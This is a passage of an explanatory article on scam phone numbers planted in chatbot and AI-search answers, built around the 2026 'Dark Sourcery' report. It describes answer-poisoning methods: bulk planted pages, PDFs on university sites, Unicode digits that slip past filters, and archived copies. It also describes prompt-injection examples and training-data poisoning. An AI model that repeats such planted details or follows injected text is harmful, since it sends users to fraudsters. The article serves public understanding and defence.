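# Fake customer service numbers in chatbot and search answers: the Israeli report of September 2026

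## How does an AI assistant find a company's phone number?

A fake customer service number is one that a scammer publishes as the number of a real company, often an airline, a bank or a travel site. Callers reach a scam call center, where staff pose as company employees and overcharge them or steal their money or data. Scammers once relied on search engines to spread these numbers. They now also reach people through AI assistants, which are chatbots and AI search features that write their own answers to questions, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity.

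In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported a campaign of this kind and named it Dark Sourcery. Its targets included Lufthansa, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026).

Airlines make good targets because their customers often need to reach a person quickly and cannot. Couch-Friedman (2026) described one such case in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*. Marcia Hannon had to rebook a group of six elderly travelers after Swiss International Air Lines changed one of their flights. The phone number on their tickets no longer worked. The airline's chat window showed 47 people ahead of her, and the number had not changed more than an hour later. She then searched Google and called the number it displayed, and a scammer answered immediately.

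### Fake support numbers before chatbots

The scam in that story can work without a chatbot. The fraud blog Scamicide has warned readers about planted support numbers since 2017 (*Scam of the day April 14 2026 phony customer service number scam*, 2026). Scammers usually built a website that looked like a company's support page and put their own phone number on it. They then bought an ad that appeared above the ordinary search results or manipulated the ranking to move the site up.

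Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of writing and linking pages so that search engines rank them higher. Scammers can abuse it to manipulate rankings, which security professionals call SEO poisoning. Bullock's *SEO Poisoning*, a post for the security company ZeroFox, listed the standard methods: stuffing pages with popular search terms, publishing on spammy sites and hijacking respectable ones. Online maps gave scammers another opportunity, since map services let the public suggest a business's details, including its phone number.

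AARP, the American association for older people, described the version of the scam that uses bought ads. It gave the case of Alan R., a New York resident who searched for Facebook support after someone hacked his account and reached an impostor who charged him to fix it. AARP also mentioned that the ads reached people through voice assistants. That detail looks more important now than it probably did then, because a voice assistant typically reads out one result, so the listener has no list to compare it with.

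Willison (2024) described a man who found a supposed Facebook support number through Google. To check it, he pasted it into Meta's own chatbot in Facebook Messenger and asked whether it was a Facebook help line. The chatbot said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer.

### One question, step by step

When a traveler asks ChatGPT "What is Lufthansa's customer service number?", the software first determines whether to search the web. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and that users can also turn on search themselves.

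If ChatGPT searches, it usually rewrites the traveler's question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to a search provider. It sometimes adds a rough location inferred from the traveler's internet address. For a traveler in Boston, the query might be "Lufthansa customer service phone number USA". After the first results come back, ChatGPT may send narrower queries.

The assistant next retrieves web pages and bases its answer on them. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this step by recording the data that ChatGPT's website streams to the browser while ChatGPT works. The researchers asked the GPT-5.5 Instant setting 80 questions, 20 times each. On average, a run used 1.45 queries, retrieved about 23 main candidate pages and cited 6.5 pages (a count that includes some supporting pages the user may not see listed). None of the 1,600 runs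 searched for the user's exact wording. A slower setting, GPT-5.4 Thinking, averaged almost 12 queries and 74 pages. A request for a phone number is a simple factual lookup, though, and even at the slower setting about nine in ten factual lookups finished after one round of searching.

The model receives an extract of text from each page and picks the passages it will use. Jiang and colleagues found that about 17% of the extracts from pages ChatGPT cited ran to 500 characters or more, against 2% of the extracts from pages it did not cite. They suggest that longer extracts may hold enough to answer from without further context, but they do not claim that length causes citation. To answer a request for a phone number, an extract needs only the company's name, the words "customer service" and a string of digits.

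Finally, the model writes a sentence or two containing the number and adds citations that the traveler can click. OpenAI's description of these steps doesn't include calling the number or checking it against an official register. The company instead advises users to open the cited source, and to rely on an authoritative one when accuracy matters.

An assistant may take a phone number for Lufthansa from a website other than Lufthansa's own. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) covers 90 days of answers to questions about home internet service in the United States. About 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the internet providers' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. The discussion site Reddit alone supplied 13% of Gemini's citations.

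The sources also change from one attempt to the next. In the GPT-5.5 Instant runs, 44.5% of the candidate pages for a question turned up in only one of the 20 attempts, and fewer than 8% turned up in 14 or more. Chen and Koudas compared pairs of runs from the same day and found that the cited pages overlapped by only 15%. So two travelers who ask about Lufthansa on the same afternoon may well get answers drawn from different pages, and one could get the airline's number while the other gets a scammer's.

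### Answers from memory

An assistant can also answer without searching. Training a language model means adjusting billions of internal values, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights end up storing a lot of factual information, which people loosely call the model's memory. When an assistant gives a phone number from memory, the traveler has no source page to open, and the number can be no newer than the training data.

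Products differ in how much they rely on what they learned in training rather than on web search. Among the systems compared in *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), Perplexity's Sonar and one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o always searched before answering, while another version of GPT-4o decided for each question whether to search.

A single answer can mix search results with the model's memory. Chen and Koudas reran their questions through OpenAI's programming interface, which lists the pages each search returned, and found that all 22,315 pages ChatGPT cited came from its own searches. But when ChatGPT named a brand that the user had not mentioned, 46% of the time no cited page named that brand. They used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and did not look at phone numbers, but their result suggests that citations may not account for every detail in an answer. Memory is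 probably a worse source for phone numbers than for brand names, because a brand's name appears often in the training text and its current phone number may hardly appear at all.

### An AI Overview and a list of links

Typing the same question into Google may bring up an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the ordinary search results, even if the user did not ask for one. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, says that users cannot turn the feature off, though they can apply a "Web" filter after searching to see only links. The page also warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

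With a list of links, users judge the results themselves. Someone looking for Lufthansa can see that one result is lufthansa.com and another is a PDF on a university's website. An AI Overview selects the sources for the user and presents a conclusion, showing the sources only as small links. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. For searches phrased as questions, the share was 64.7%. These rates may not hold exactly for customer service searches, but a traveler who types a full question seems much more likely to get an AI Overview than one who types a few keywords.

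Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes the sources of its AI answers as "top web results", but measurements fit that description only loosely. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Grossman (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared Google's links, AI Overviews and Gemini on the same queries and found an average overlap in sources below 0.2, where 1 means identical. Part of the gap may come from what Google calls query fan-out, in which the model generates several related searches and also uses their results in the answer. Fan-out cannot fully explain the gap, at least for Gemini, because Chen and Koudas checked Gemini's own rewritten queries and still found only 5.6% of its cited pages in Google's top ten.

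This gap has created a trade called generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing pages so that AI assistants are more likely to use and cite them. The security company Aurascape, quoted by Gizmodo, said GEO aims to "be the single piece of content that the AI assistant chooses", rather than to rank high in a list, as SEO does. Many honest businesses pay for both.

Whether GEO is distinct from ordinary SEO is disputed. Google tells website owners that SEO still works for its AI features, because they use the same index and ranking systems as its search engine, and that many GEO "hacks" do nothing. Chen and Koudas found some support for this. When they compared pages within the same website, popular GEO additions such as FAQ sections brought no significant gain in citations, but pages whose titles and paragraphs closely matched the questions people ask did better. A good Google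 ranking is a poor guide to which pages ChatGPT retrieves, however. Of the pages it retrieved, 97% were absent from Google's top 50 for the same queries, although about half of them came from websites that did appear there.

### Four causes of a wrong number

The wrong number in an answer about Lufthansa could have got there in several ways, and press coverage often runs them together.

**Invention by the model.** A language model produces likely text, and a likely-looking phone number can be wrong. In June 2025 Barry Smethurst, a record shop worker in the United Kingdom, asked Meta's assistant on WhatsApp how to contact the train company TransPennine Express. It gave him the number of James Gray, a property executive with no connection to the railway, according to *Meta AI says man's number is a company helpline*. Gray had posted the number on his own website, so the assistant may have copied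 it from there rather than made it up. Meta said the number had the same first five digits as the real helpline. Either way, the model invented the connection between Gray's number and the train company, and no scammer was involved. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) classes the episode as a malfunction.

Retrieval reduces this kind of error but doesn't eliminate it. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that 4.1% conflicted with the pages cited for them.

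**Poisoned training data** is false material that somebody spreads online, a developer collects with the rest of the web, and a model learns. The best-documented case concerns a web address rather than a phone number. In November 2024 a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token, and the code ChatGPT wrote sent his digital wallet's key to a scammer's address. He lost about $2,500 within half an hour of running it. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, then tested four models, without any web search, on ordinary programming requests derived from known scam sites and found malicious addresses in 4.24% of the resulting code. They also point out that this is hard to clean up, because a search engine can delist a harmful page, but what a model has learned stays in its weights after the page is gone.

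An AI assistant reads web pages and emails as text and can treat a sentence in them as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a harmless demonstration by Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech. He left a note on his website asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Microsoft's Copilot did. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) reports a more dangerous version, in which concealed text in an email made Gemini's summary display a false security warning with a phone number to call.

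An assistant can pick up a fake number from a planted page, which is a post, PDF, review or site that a scammer publishes to pass off a phone number, address or link as a company's own. The page doesn't need to contain any instructions to the model. The assistant finds it in a search, treats it as a source and repeats what is on it. In Aurascape's tests, for example, Perplexity gave a scammer's number when asked for the Emirates reservations number. When Gizmodo tried later, Perplexity declined to give any number and sent the reporter to the airline's website.

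Planted pages and poisoned training data are easily confused because both begin with a scammer filling the web with false numbers. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) quoted David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd, who blamed models that learn "indiscriminately" from everything and cannot unlearn it. Gizmodo instead interpreted Aurascape's cases as assistants retrieving false numbers, with the models themselves intact. That interpretation fits better with how AI Overviews work. They draw on pages retrieved at the time of the search, so a fake number can appear in one even if it was not in the model's training data. Google could then remove the number by dropping the page from its index, though the number could return if another page contained it.

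NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) described a campaign to get fake phone numbers, email addresses and links into AI answers. Globes described posts planted on government and university websites and on social networks, along with archived copies that assistants kept using after the originals were removed. It also wrote that hackers "contaminate the databases" behind chatbots, which could suggest a break-in or tampering with training data. What it described is usually called answer poisoning, which means changing what an assistant tells people by planting content in the sources it retrieves, without breaking into the assistant.

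## What did the Israeli researchers report?

Lasker, Simon and Haziz published their findings on the website of Vigilance Security, a cybersecurity company. All three served in classified Israeli intelligence units and now live in New York, according to *סומכים על התשובות מה-AI?* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site mako. It was posted on Thursday, September 24, and appears to be the earliest coverage. Globes covered the story the following Monday and wrote that the study had come out in the United States "last week", so the report probably appeared between September 20 and 24.

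NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli site, covered the study on September 25. It covered it again two days later, this time drawing on the defense news site Israel Defense and using the name Dark Sourcery.

The four articles published over five days probably draw on one press text. The mako article and the first NEWSru.co.il article match almost sentence for sentence, and mako and Globes carry the same long quotation from Lasker. Globes doesn't mention trying any of the searches itself. For now, the evidence for the findings is mostly the researchers' own account.

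The researchers also have a commercial interest. A security company that publicizes a threat can expect some worried businesses to become its customers. Lasker ended his statement to the press by calling the lack of protection "the systemic gap we are working to close today", which sounds much like a sales pitch. Globes introduced the three men by their military service and didn't mention Vigilance. Their commercial interest is a good reason to look closely at how they counted, but it doesn't make the findings wrong. Much of what the public knows about these scams comes from companies that sell protection against them.

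### How the system identified an attack

The researchers built a system that collected answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews and examined the sources behind them. They focused on questions in English. According to NEWSru.co.il, the system treated an answer as an attack if it contained a wrong contact detail, such as a phone number, web address or email address, and that detail came from a source apparently created to spread false information.

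Suppose ChatGPT is asked how to reach Lufthansa about a canceled flight, and it replies with a phone number and cites a PDF on a university's website. To apply the definition, the system has to confirm that the number isn't Lufthansa's, trace it to the PDF, and then classify the PDF as a plant or an honest mistake. If the number is wrong and the PDF looks like a plant, the system records an attack on Lufthansa's customers.

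The definition excludes many wrong answers. It doesn't cover a number that a model makes up, because there is no deceptive source for the system to flag. It also doesn't cover the TransPennine Express mix-up, because James Gray's website was genuine, or an old number from a legitimate directory. The researchers were looking specifically for answer poisoning, so their results don't measure how often assistants get phone numbers wrong.

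The link from page to answer is probably the strongest part of the method. A ten-digit phone number has billions of possible values, so if ChatGPT gives a false number that also appears on the page it cites, coincidence is very unlikely. The model could have learned the number in training and cited the page afterwards, but that seems unlikely if a scammer put the number online recently, and the scammer would still be its source.

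It is hard to establish that a number is wrong. An airline may run separate lines for each country, for lost baggage and for its frequent flyer program, so a genuine number could easily be missing from the list the system checks against. Flagging a number only if its source is also deceptive should remove most of those false alarms.

Deciding whether a source is deceptive takes judgment. Globes described call centers that offer to do what the customer wants, such as changing a flight, and charge far more than the official price. An independent travel agency might do much the same while being honest about who runs its page, whereas a planted page passes itself off as Lufthansa's. Many real pages probably fall somewhere in between, with the airline's name in large letters and a disclaimer at the bottom. Globes reported no error rate for these judgments and didn't mention whether a person reviewed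 them.

### The brands and the pages

The system had found attacks on the customers of 374 brands when the report came out. Globes and NEWSru.co.il together named 12 of them:

- **Airlines:** American Airlines, Delta, Emirates, Lufthansa, Qatar Airways and United Airlines
- **Travel sites:** Airbnb and TripAdvisor
- **Banks:** Bank of America, Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo

All four banks and half of the airlines are American, perhaps because the researchers asked in English. We can infer little from them about the risk to customers of a German or Brazilian bank. Scammers might make less effort in other languages because fewer people would see the result, but they might also find it easier because fewer honest pages would compete with theirs.

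According to mako, the false details included email addresses, login pages and software updates as well as phone numbers. A fake support line needs someone to answer and persuade the caller, while a fake login page can collect passwords without any staff.

The researchers also said they had found tens of thousands of malicious pages. Spread evenly over 374 brands, 20,000 pages would be about 53 per brand and 90,000 would be about 240, though the pages are surely spread much less evenly. Even at the lower figure, the people behind them seem to publish in bulk rather than rely on one convincing fake site.

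Globes gave another figure, thousands of new malicious posts every day, and it is unclear how the two figures fit together. At 3,000 a day, a month would produce 90,000 posts. The system may have been running for only a few weeks, or it may catch only a small part of what scammers publish. The daily figure may also be an estimate for the whole web, while the total covers only pages that the researchers collected. Page counts measure how much scammers publish. Because a malicious page may never reach an assistant's answer, researchers would have to examine the answers to learn how often the tactic works.

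Globes wrote that "hacker groups" were running automated campaigns but offered no evidence that the groups work together, although the name Dark Sourcery suggests a single operation. Fake Delta numbers and fake Chase login pages could come from unrelated people who have learned the same method. If so, shutting down one group would leave most of the problem in place.

### What "374 brands" counts

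The scammers target the customers of the 374 companies, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone broke into the companies. It also doesn't count victims, calls or stolen dollars.

Under the definition above, one bad answer from one assistant would be enough to put a brand on the list. For example, if a fake number appeared in one of every thousand answers about Delta and one of every three about Lufthansa, Lufthansa's customers would be at far greater risk, but each airline would add one to the total.

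The total also covers every kind of false detail. A bank could be on the list because of a fake login page, even if every assistant gave its phone number correctly. The number of brands with a fake phone number could therefore be lower than 374. Globes didn't break the total down by type of detail or by assistant, so readers can't tell from it whether ChatGPT or Gemini is safer to ask.

A more basic gap is that Globes reported neither how many brands the system checked nor how many questions it asked. The system found attacks on 374 brands, which would be nearly all the large companies it checked if it checked 400, but fewer than 4% if it checked 10,000. By contrast, *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a test by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, states that it covered 178 prompts and seven models.

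The more questions the system asks, the more targeted brands it is likely to find. If a planted number appears in 1% of answers about an airline, the system has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once in 10 questions and about a 95% chance in 300. With enough questions, nearly every brand that scammers have targeted would end up on the list, even if the fake numbers rarely appeared in answers. Globes wrote that the system had "so far" detected attacks on 374 brands, so the researchers may well still be adding to the list.

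The figure is therefore best read as a minimum. If the system's judgments are sound, scammers got false details into answers about at least 374 brands. The count doesn't measure how often an ordinary customer would see them.

### Can anyone else reproduce it?

The researchers stressed that most of their results were statistical, NEWSru.co.il reported. The same question didn't produce the fake number every time. This is expected if an assistant retrieves different pages from one attempt to the next, since a planted page can mislead a customer only when the assistant retrieves it.

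This makes the findings hard to check, and OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible". A failed check means more if the checker asked many times. The table shows the chance of seeing a fake number at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Share of answers with the fake number | Chance of seeing it in 5 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
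| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

Five attempts that all return the right number are weak evidence that the fake one never appears, because they could easily miss a fake number that appears only rarely. The evidence is weaker still if the attempts aren't independent, and five made from one account on one afternoon may draw on much the same pages. The scammer's page may also have gone offline since the researchers saw it.

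Even a rare failure can do a lot of damage on services with this many users. If people asked an assistant for a particular bank's number 100,000 times and 1% of the answers gave a scammer's number instead, that would be 1,000 wrong answers. These figures are made up, and the real ones can't be worked out from the researchers' count.

Globes wrote that the researchers gave OpenAI documented evidence of active scams. A saved answer with its cited page can show that the assistant gave a false number once, which establishes that the problem exists. To estimate how common it is, an outsider would need the full record, including every question, the date, the number of attempts and all the correct answers. Nobody outside the team appears to have published a repeat of the test.

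Someone also has to call the numbers to find out whether they reach scammers. The definition of an attack concerns the answer and its source, so a wrong number on a deceptive page could count even if it is disconnected. Globes described what happens to callers and included a screenshot that it labeled a spoof Lufthansa call center, so the researchers presumably looked into some of these operations. Globes didn't report how many of the numbers they called.

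### Earlier warnings

Fake contact details in AI answers were known before September 2026. More than a year earlier, the security company Netcraft had warned that criminals were writing pages to get phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, into chatbots' answers. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netcraft asked the model GPT-4.1 for the login pages of 50 well-known brands. Netcraft's warning was about web addresses, but it already involved pages written for AI as well as for human readers.

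Public reports of fake phone numbers followed within weeks. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud*, an August 2025 entry in a database of AI incidents, recorded that scammers had exploited Google's and OpenAI's systems to display fake customer service numbers, and that users had lost money. In December 2025, Aurascape reported that attackers were manipulating public web content so that AI tools recommended scam support numbers. In August 2026, seven weeks before Dark Sourcery, the Russian security site SecurityLab stated in a headline that GEO doubled phishing's chances of getting into ChatGPT's answers.

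Earlier accounts had already described the scam and the use of GEO to spread it, but mostly through individual cases. The Israeli team mainly added breadth, applying one definition of an attack to three widely used products and reporting results for hundreds of brands. They also reported the problem to Google and OpenAI as a security flaw, and both companies rejected the report.

Aurascape had already found Perplexity giving out a scammer's number for Emirates. Nine months later the Israeli team, testing different assistants, listed Emirates among its 374 brands. Aurascape sells AI security products, so it isn't disinterested either. But two companies using different tools both found scammers targeting the same airline's customers, which makes it less likely that the Israeli result is an artifact of one system's judgments.

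## How do scammers plant the numbers?

Scammers publish a fake number where an assistant might look for a company's contact details, and they try to keep enough copies online that the assistant retrieves one. Security companies that study this usually see the pages and phone numbers but not the people behind them.

### Choosing a company and a moment

NEWSru.co.il reported that the Dark Sourcery pages dealt with stressful situations such as a canceled flight, a refund, a locked bank account or a money transfer. A traveler whose flight has just been canceled is more likely to call the first number on the screen than to look for the airline's own contact page.

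Other planted pages don't mention an emergency. *Engine Fault* (Woodard, 2025), a report for the security company Cyjax, described more than 150 fake support pages that looked like general contact guides. They covered 14 airlines, from Lufthansa and Singapore Airlines to Breeze, a small American carrier. One of the 14 was Swiss, the airline Marcia Hannon was trying to reach.

All of these pages gave the same phone number. If one call center can pose as any airline, the scammers need only a few more pages to add another, which may be why small carriers appear beside famous ones. A small airline may also be an easier target, because fewer legitimate pages list its real number.

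### Producing pages in bulk

Woodard's pages were unstyled plain text, which the software that collects pages for a search engine can read easily, though a person might wonder why an airline's support page had no logo. The Singapore Airlines page repeated the phone number nine times. Each site opened with links to ten more fake help pages, and search engines often rank a page higher when other pages link to it.

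AI has made phishing pages easier to write. Information Security Buzz quoted the security company Netcraft, which had found more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages on GitBook, a service for publishing documentation. Many imitated product manuals or support hubs for cryptocurrency users. Netcraft later saw similar pages aimed at the travel industry.

The most detailed account of bulk publishing concerns advertising rather than fraud. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese network that sells GEO to ordinary brands. The researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts published them. They then used the brand names in those accounts' other articles to find more accounts. They identified 3,755 accounts on three platforms and analyzed 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 articles that the researchers judged to be paid promotion.

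The network reused titles heavily. One pattern, for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Some accounts worked in fixed pairs across platforms, and the second typically posted a matching title about half an hour after the first. The accounts had very few followers. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the median was nine. The network depended on search engines and assistants to find its articles.

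Tang and colleagues also found accounts that mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. The researchers excluded these accounts as a separate operation, so their figures don't measure the hotline trade. But the accounts show that fake hotlines and paid recommendations appear on the same platforms.

### Layouts, PDFs and unusual characters

Many planted pages pose a customer's question and answer it with the fake number. An assistant needs only a short extract from such a page to answer the same question. Woodard found a more technical version in an older campaign against customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a page carried a machine-readable label that identified it to Google as a list of frequently asked questions. Google can show answers from pages with this label in a drop-down box, where a searcher may read the number without opening the page.

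The layout may matter less than the wording, because Chen and Koudas found no significant gain from FAQ sections. Scammers may be following the same GEO advice as honest businesses, including advice that doesn't work.

NEWSru.co.il singled out PDFs among the documents in Dark Sourcery. Many websites let strangers upload a document, perhaps with an application or a support request, even though they don't let them edit pages. Search engines index the text of PDFs much as they index web pages.

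PDFs can also get past security filters. *From Attachments to SEO* (Stivala, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) examined clickbait PDFs, which contain no malware but persuade readers to click through to a harmful site. Antivirus systems gave them low risk scores, and blocklists of harmful web addresses had limited coverage. A PDF with a scam phone number is probably even harder to catch, because it doesn't need a link.

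Scammers also put emojis and special Unicode characters in phone numbers to get past filters, according to Globes. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, includes several versions of each digit. A circled 5, for example, has a different code from an ordinary 5, so a filter that looks for a known scam number in ordinary digits can miss the same number in circled ones. A language model was probably trained on both versions and can often read them as the same digit. It may then print the number in ordinary digits, so the user doesn't see the odd characters that could have warned them. Globes gave no example, and it is unclear how common the trick is.

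### Where the pages go

A planted page gains some of the reputation of the government or university website that hosts it. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*, published in July 2025, described a search for a travel company's contact details. One of the first results was a PDF on the University of Michigan's shared drive that gave false details. The drive held dozens of similar PDFs about companies in several industries, all from the previous 24 hours. ZeroFox found other fake contact details on sites belonging to the University of Texas, Texas A&M and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator.

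Press accounts often call such sites hacked, and some are. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues, 2024) covers 4.6 million clickbait PDFs on 177,835 hosts, using data collected in 2022 and 2023. Thousands of the sites ran outdated software, and the researchers identified eight components that scammers had probably used to upload files. Some cloud storage folders let anyone add a file. Among the ordinary websites that the researchers could sort by subject, education sites had the most PDF links.

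A scammer doesn't always have to break into a site. ZeroFox advised universities and government bodies to add logins or anti-bot checks to their upload pages, which implies that some accept files from anyone. An open upload form would make it easy to plant pages on trusted sites, which Gizmodo described as the harder method.

Scammers also post numbers on social media, review sites and free website builders, which have less prestige but almost unlimited space. NEWSru.co.il's list for Dark Sourcery included Instagram, Tumblr, Medium, GitHub Pages and Google Sites, along with fundraising sites, job sites and LeetCode, where programmers practice for job interviews. A search engine can index a public post on LeetCode even though Lufthansa's customers have no reason to visit the site.

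Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* described YouTube channels that posted low-quality videos with airline names and scam numbers packed into the descriptions. The scam can work even if nobody watches the videos, since an assistant can take the number from the description. On Yelp, scammers put numbers into fake reviews that looked like ordinary customer feedback.

Stivala and colleagues checked the free website builders in their data and found that people could publish a site without a credit card or a valid email address. Woodard's airline pages all used a free hosting service from Cloudflare.

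Posting the same number on many sites also makes it look as if independent sources agree. Someone who checks an assistant's answer against two or three other pages may find the scammer's number on all of them, even though one person could have written every page. ZeroFox saw scammers repeat their false details on the book site Goodreads and share long lists of links on Pastebin, a site for posting plain text. ZeroFox thought the reposting was meant to help search engines find the pages.

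Publishing more pages doesn't necessarily work better, though. When Tang and colleagues asked AI assistants shopping questions, a brand's chance of appearing in an answer was unrelated to how many articles it had published in the previous year. The host seemed to matter more. Among accounts that had promoted the brands in one set of questions, assistants cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao but only 4 of 391 on Bilibili. Baijiahao belongs to Baidu, whose assistant relied on it heavily. Phone numbers may work differently from product recommendations. But if assistants favor certain hosts and scammers can't tell which, that would help explain why Dark Sourcery's pages turned up on so many unrelated sites.

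### How planted pages outlast takedowns

When a university deletes a planted PDF, a copy may survive elsewhere. Globes gave the example of archive.org, a nonprofit library that saves dated copies of public web pages. The university has no control over that copy, and an assistant that finds it can still repeat the number. Search engines also store text from the pages they visit, so a deleted page can still influence results until the search engine checks it again.

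Globes's conclusion that archived copies make individual takedowns futile seems too strong. An archived copy sits on archive.org rather than on the university's site, so it may rank lower in a search. Globes also gave no figures on how often assistants use these copies, and the other investigations of fake numbers don't mention archived copies.

Ordinary copies may be a bigger problem. In the Chinese advertising network, most assistants reached the articles mainly through copies on news portals and other sites. Those copies would survive if a platform closed the original account. The accounts were also easy to replace. More than half of those that joined in 2025 had published no promotions in the 60 days before the researchers collected their data, but newer accounts kept the network growing.

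Scammers can also return to the same host. Stivala and colleagues notified 1,545 affected parties about clickbait PDFs on their systems. Many of the PDFs were removed, but new ones later appeared on 97% of the notified websites, which suggests that most owners had deleted the files without closing the route used to upload them.

Publishers can change their style, too. In March 2026, a national television program in China exposed how GEO sellers used ranked lists to promote products. Ranked lists fell from half of the network's promotions on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles built around a buyer's question became more common. The broadcast may not have caused the change, but a filter trained on one style of planted page could soon be out of date.

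### Aurascape's tests

In December 2025, the security company Aurascape published *When AI Recommends Scammers*, which traced fake airline numbers from planted pages to assistants' answers. Its researchers asked Perplexity for the official Emirates reservations number and received a scam call center's American number, labeled as the official hotline. A separate question about booking a British Airways flight produced the same number, described as "commonly used".

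Google's AI Overview gave several fraudulent numbers for Emirates, with step-by-step booking instructions. According to Frank on Fraud, it cited ten sources, including pages that appeared to be on government and university sites. Aurascape found planted material on compromised government and university websites, WordPress blogs, YouTube and Yelp.

In several tests, an assistant gave the airline's real contact details but took other information from pages that contained scam numbers. A study that counts only wrong answers would miss these cases, even though the assistant might have given the customer a scammer's number if it had used a different passage. Aurascape's announcement gave examples but no failure rate, so it shows that the method worked but not how often.

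Earlier reports make it hard to accept Aurascape's belief that this was the first real-world campaign of its kind. Five months before, ZeroFox had described fake numbers in PDFs on government and university sites and said that language models were treating them as credible. Woodard's airline report, published in October, cited a Reddit user who had searched for United Airlines' number and received the same scam number from Google's AI.

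Aurascape can more plausibly claim to be the first to have run its own tests on named assistants and examined the pages behind the answers. ZeroFox's detailed example was an ordinary search result, and Woodard relied on the Reddit post for evidence of an AI answer.

### Are the same people behind these campaigns?

Aurascape's findings and Dark Sourcery both involve Emirates, and every kind of host that Aurascape named also appears in NEWSru.co.il's list. Dark Sourcery covers many more companies, including banks, and a wider range of websites.

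| Investigation | Targets | Where the pages appeared | Evidence of a common operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroFox, July 2025 | A travel company and firms in other industries | University and government sites, Goodreads, Pastebin | Similar files posted in bulk |
| Woodard, October 2025 | 14 airlines | Cloudflare's free hosting | One phone number on all the pages |
| Aurascape, December 2025 | Emirates and British Airways | Government and university sites, WordPress, YouTube, Yelp | The same number in answers about both airlines |
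| Dark Sourcery, September 2026 | Airlines, travel sites and banks | The same kinds of site, plus social media, other free hosts, and job and fundraising sites | None in the press accounts |

The overlap is weak evidence that a single group is responsible. Anyone can post a Yelp review or open a free website, and Emirates is an obvious target for anyone who wants calls from travelers. Unrelated scammers could easily arrive at the same methods, especially after security companies described them publicly.

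A shared phone number would be better evidence of a connection, as it was for Woodard's 14 airlines. The number she published differs from the Emirates number that Gizmodo reprinted from Aurascape's report. This doesn't rule out a connection, since one call center can use many numbers, but no published evidence links the operators in Aurascape's study to those behind Dark Sourcery. Aurascape published technical details of the campaign it studied for other investigators to use, so the Israeli team could check them against the tens of thousands of pages it collected.

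## Why does the assistant repeat a planted number as fact?

An assistant may give the scammer's number even though it usually has other pages to draw on besides the planted one. Ariel Simon, one of the Israeli researchers, said this happens because the fake number is on reputable sites and many other pages seem to confirm it. His colleague Dan Lasker said in a statement carried by Globes that customers, too, find a number entirely trustworthy when an AI presents it as fact and several sources corroborate it.

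Experiments support the second half of Simon's explanation better than the first. They also point to a factor he left out, how closely a page's wording matches the question.

### Relevance in place of accuracy

A search engine looks for pages that match a query, and a false page can match perfectly. Hal Triedman, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that language models often use similarity to the query as a stand-in for accuracy. He said a snippet of 11 to 15 words can be especially convincing if it reads much like the question.

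This suits scammers, who can title a page "Lufthansa customer service phone number USA" and put their number on the next line. An airline's real page may just be called "Help and contact" and show a number only after the visitor picks a country.

Some assistants also often answer from search snippets without opening a page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave seven model configurations the same search results. Depending on the configuration, they answered from snippets alone between 2.6% and 76% of the time. Those answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The models chose when to open a page, so some of that difference may come from the questions. A snippet from a planted page can show the phone number but leave out the warning signs around it, such as links to ten other fake help pages.

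### Thirteen words on a Reddit page

Early research on this kind of manipulation used simpler setups. The original GEO paper showed in 2024 that authoritative language, quotations and statistics could affect whether a page appeared in an AI answer, but it largely assumed that the search would return the page. PoisonedRAG showed that a few malicious texts in a document collection could make a system give the answer an attacker had chosen, assuming the attacker could add texts to the collection.

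Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov assumed neither in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research programs, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. For each topic, they picked the user-written page that the searches returned most often, frequently a Reddit thread. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented business to that page's snippet, without posting anything false on the live web.

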